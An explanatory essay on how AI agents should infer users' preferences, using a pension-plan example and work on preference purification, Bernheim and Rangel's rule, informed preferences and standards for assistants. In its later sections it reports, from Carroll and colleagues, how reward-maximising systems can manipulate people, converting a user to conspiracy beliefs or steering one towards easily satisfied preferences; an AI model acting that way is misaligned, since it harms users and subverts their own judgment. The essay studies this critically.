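A dot begins with information from ChatGPT's memory and learns how the user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The user chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot learns the user's preferences and way of thinking as they work together. The English version, *Introducing dots*, calls dots "an extension of you". As described, a dot is closer to Clatterbuck and colleagues' proxy agent than to a menu of preset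 attitudes.

An agent that learns about a user over months needn't depend on a single answer. But a remark from an old conversation can be as out of date as an old risk score, and the user may not realise that the agent still relies on it.

Approvals are also weaker evidence of preferences than they seem. A user who approves a $300 flight finds it acceptable, but she might have preferred a cheaper one with a tighter connection that she never saw. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, where a system assumes someone compared alternatives she never looked at. What the user lets the agent do without approval may be better evidence of her attitude to risk, although it probably depends as much on how far she trusts the software.

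## Arguments about which answer a system should follow

Suppose a woman is deciding between two pension plans. The cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of paying $20,000 a year and a 10 percent chance of paying $15,000. The bold plan has a 30 percent chance of paying $40,000 and a 70 percent chance of paying $10,000. When her pension program shows her both, she chooses the cautious one. When asked what guaranteed income she would value as much as each plan, she says $19,000 for the cautious plan and $22,000 for the bold one. This is the same preference reversal found in the betting experiments.

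She gives the same answers a month later, so random error is unlikely to explain the conflict between her choices and her prices. The program could check her prices by asking her to choose between each plan and a guaranteed sum, as Tversky and colleagues did with bets. But this test also relies on choices, so someone who trusts prices more could conclude that her choices are wrong. The program still has to invest her money, and more data might describe the conflict more precisely without settling which answer reflects her preference.

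### Correcting the answers

Many behavioural economists would treat at least one of her answers as a mistake and try to work out what she would have said had she not made it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In an influential version, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler compare people's decisions with the ones they would make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

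Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this approach and describe a numerical version of it. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed that version for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's answers to estimate how much weight the patient gave to each probability, then replaces those weights with the actual probabilities.

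If the woman values income in proportion to its amount, her prices imply that she gave a weight of 0.4 to a 30 percent chance and 0.8 to a 90 percent chance.

| Plan | Her price | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $15,000 + 0.8 × $5,000 = $19,000 | $15,000 + 0.9 × $5,000 = $19,500 |
| Bold | $10,000 + 0.4 × $30,000 = $22,000 | $10,000 + 0.3 × $30,000 = $19,000 |

The corrected prices favour the cautious plan by $500, which matches her choice. The program could now buy that plan and tell her it is what she really wanted.

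Infante and colleagues object that this method doesn't identify an error in anyone's reasoning. The woman read on the form that the chance was 30 percent, and she would say so if asked. The weight of 0.4 describes her answer and needn't reflect a false belief. To call the corrected answer hers, the economist has to assume that she has a hidden capacity for reasoning that would produce consistent preferences if ordinary psychology didn't interfere. Infante and colleagues call this an inner rational agent and argue that it has no known psychological basis.

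They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine that Joe acquires perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control, but keeps his tastes. He now knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this may not settle which matters more to him. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning when he takes whichever is more prominent, so removing all his errors might not make his choices more consistent.

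Hausman replied that some cases are clear without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues answered that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking him which situation shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

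*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers defenders of purification a better reply. Purified preferences could be the preferences a person would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another. This definition doesn't require an inner agent or a hidden process in the mind, but it doesn't give the pension program an answer, because the woman could become consistent either by lowering her price for the bold plan or by choosing it.

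Correcting a person's choices is easier to justify when there is a standard outside that person's own judgment. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical energy has probably made a mistake. They also accept a procedure called regularisation, in which a professional adjusts a client's answers to fit a model without claiming to have found the client's true preferences. A pension program could adjust answers in the same way if it made no such claim, but its designers would have to defend the model as their own choice.

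### Ranking only where the answers agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to respect people's choices without guessing what lies behind them. They describe each choice by the set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options, that may affect the choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. Their rule is roughly:

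x ranks above y if the person never chooses y in any admissible situation (X, d) that includes both

The rule covers choices, so the woman's prices count only if they determine which plan she gets. Suppose the program would give her whichever plan she prices higher. She then gets the cautious plan under one format and the bold plan under the other, so neither plan ranks above the other, and the rule gives the program no reason to pick either.

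The rule can still eliminate some options. People would presumably choose the cautious plan over a third plan with the same odds that paid $1,000 a year less, in both formats. The rule also helps when an arbitrary number affects what someone will pay. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one, much like the averages in Ariely and colleagues' experiment. Buying it for $10 would clearly make him better off and buying it for $70 would clearly be a mistake, but the rule doesn't settle whether he should buy it for $30.

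The rule can also identify a best option when choices are circular. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, a person offered two options at a time chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chooses a when all three are available. Because the person has chosen a when c was available, the rule does not rank c above a. It still ranks a above b and b above c, so a is the only option with nothing ranked above it. This works only if the planner knows, or can predict, what the person would choose from all three.

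The main objection is that the rule gives no guidance when a program most needs it. Bernheim and Rangel are prepared "to live with whatever ambiguity remains", but a pension program has to use a default, and whoever sets the default makes the decision. Splitting the woman's money between the plans wouldn't avoid the problem, because the mixture is a new option she has neither chosen nor priced.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest reducing the ambiguity by excluding choices in which people misunderstood their options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know traffic comes from the right. The pension program could discard the woman's prices if a test showed she thought the question was about the largest possible payout. If she understood both questions, the program would have no such reason to discard either answer.

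The program could also ask her which format she trusts more. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer would be just another choice, and that giving it special authority would need a separate justification. The program could not settle the matter by majority either, because a designer can produce any number of versions of one format. For example, ten choice questions and one pricing question would probably yield a majority for the cautious plan.

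The designer therefore has to decide which formats are admissible. A designer who admitted only direct choices would rank the cautious plan first, while one who also admitted prices would leave the two plans unranked. Bernheim and Rangel defend their framework on the grounds that it at least reveals the source of such disagreements.

### Asking under better conditions

The program could instead give the woman more information and time, then ask again. An informed preference is what someone would want if they knew more and, in some versions, had thought harder. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider this a partial solution that works when people change their minds because they have learned something. The woman may not have noticed that the bold plan will probably leave her with $10,000 a year. If she lowers her price after noticing this, the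 program has more reason to follow her new answer than her old one.

Leonard Savage, who developed a version of expected utility theory, left a detailed account of reflecting on his own answers. He considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

- A certain $500,000, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing
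- An 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance at the larger prize in the second, a combination that violates his theory. He then rewrote both choices as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 mattered. For those 11, both choices required him to decide whether to give up $500,000 for 10 chances in 11 of winning $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error.

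Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reasoning, but they doubt that it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He went with his answer to the rewritten question because he felt surer of it. Someone who felt surer of their answers to the original questions might have kept both and given up the theory.

It is hard to decide who should set the conditions for reflection in a pension program. The program could show the woman a monthly budget on $10,000 a year, or describe the retirement that $40,000 would buy. Both would be accurate and relevant, but they might lead her to opposite answers.

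Even hunger can affect people's choices. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they decided in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. If the snack will arrive in the late afternoon, when workers are hungry again, those who chose while hungry may have a better idea of what they will want, even though the choices made after lunch may seem more trustworthy.

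A defender of informed preferences can reply that almost anyone would agree that clients should know the correct odds and not be rushed by a salesperson. These requirements rule out some bad answers, but they leave several reasonable ways of informing the woman, which might not all lead to the same plan.

### Standards for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system with broad responsibilities, such as an assistant that works across many parts of someone's life for years. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a system should treat preferences as information and follow standards suited to its role. They accept that a single score for what someone wants may be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, because people are often willing to trade quality against cost.

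They think chatbot developers already use such standards, even though the developers describe their methods as matching human preferences. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally want it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant for general-purpose assistants. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one area applies in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also considers the person's deeper values and other people's interests. For the woman in the example, it would explain that her two answers conflict, show what each would mean for her retirement, and leave the decision to her.

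This doesn't settle what the program should do if she asks it to decide. A stricter standard could, for example by excluding any plan with a substantial chance of paying less than $12,000 a year. But that would rule out the bold plan even for someone who understood the risk and wanted to take it. Because a standard can override people's wishes, it matters a great deal who writes it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on its standards. They leave the details to society, but pension savers, firms and regulators might well disagree about them. Still, the public can inspect and debate a minimum income more easily than a firm's estimate of one woman's hidden preferences.

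### Earlier and later answers

A person's answers can also conflict because she gave them at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant helps her order, it respects her present wishes but defeats her earlier instruction, which was meant to hold her to a healthy diet.

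Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict between choosing in advance and choosing in the moment. Some people trust the advance choice because it is further from temptation, while others trust the later one because they think people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Choices alone can't settle this disagreement, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating the time of choice as an ancillary condition and leaving the two options unranked.

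Always following the earlier answer can have very bad results. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. An assistant that followed only his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway. A pension program with the same policy would invest a 60-year-old client's savings at the level of risk she wanted at 35.

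A program could try to combine a person's wishes from different times, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that this approach treats someone as a collection of moments and ignores what unites those moments as one person.

Why a person's answer changed may matter more than when it changed. If the woman moves to the cautious plan because she has learned more about the bold one, her later answer deserves more weight. It deserves less if she has resigned herself to a poor pension because nobody offered her a better one. The kidney surveys showed how hard it is to tell a change of mind from noise, and a program would also have to identify what caused the change.

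### Systems that change what people want

Sometimes the system itself changes a person's preferences. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though nobody designed it to manipulate him.

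Planning over a shorter period would prevent this, but it could encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately but loses a site its users' trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term is more likely to favour it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning period is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

A designer can't tell from the ratings whether the influence is harmful. The same ratings could come from a music student who hates practising scales at first but later values it. To distinguish the student's case from Bob's, the designer needs a view about which ways of changing people are legitimate.

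Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a system whose actions can change people's preferences. These included satisfying a person's initial preferences, their final ones, or the ones they would have developed without the system. Every objective either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical.

One of the cautious objectives requires the system's policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might end up with. For Bob, only inaction meets this requirement. The objective resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule and has a similar weakness. Inaction is not a neutral default for a pension, because leaving the woman's savings in cash would also be an investment decision.

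Agents that help users form preferences can hardly avoid influencing those preferences. If developers reward such an agent only for users' eventual satisfaction, it may learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. For example, Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she was happy with a diet that would once have horrified her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, argue in their later paper that a good assistant should let people's values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating them. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to distinguish such change from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of which wishes count when someone changes.

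### A returnable purchase and a pension

The table applies the four positions to an agent buying $20 headphones that the user can return, and to the woman's pension.

| Position | Headphones | Pension |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the answers | Fix clear mistakes, such as paying more for an identical pair | Adjust for estimated biases and justify the model |
| Rank only where answers agree | Exclude any pair that loses to another in every format, then pick from the rest | Exclude plans in the same way, then apply an openly stated default |
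| Ask under better conditions | Explain the features most likely to matter, then ask once | Explain both plans, allow time, and ask again in more than one way |
| Follow standards for the role | Stay within budget and make returns easy | Meet the adviser's duties, explain the conflict and help her decide |

For the headphones, the four policies would usually work about equally well, because a poor choice does little harm and the user can send them back. But if she keeps them, that is only weak evidence that the agent chose well, because people may keep something they wouldn't have bought. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had received a mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12.

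In the pension case, the policies could put the same woman in different plans. The corrected prices favour the cautious plan, as would a standard requiring at least $12,000 a year. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she would get the default plan. If the program asked again under better conditions, she might choose either plan. She could switch later, but switching wouldn't restore money she had already lost or growth she had missed, so later answers can't correct a bad start the way a refund can.
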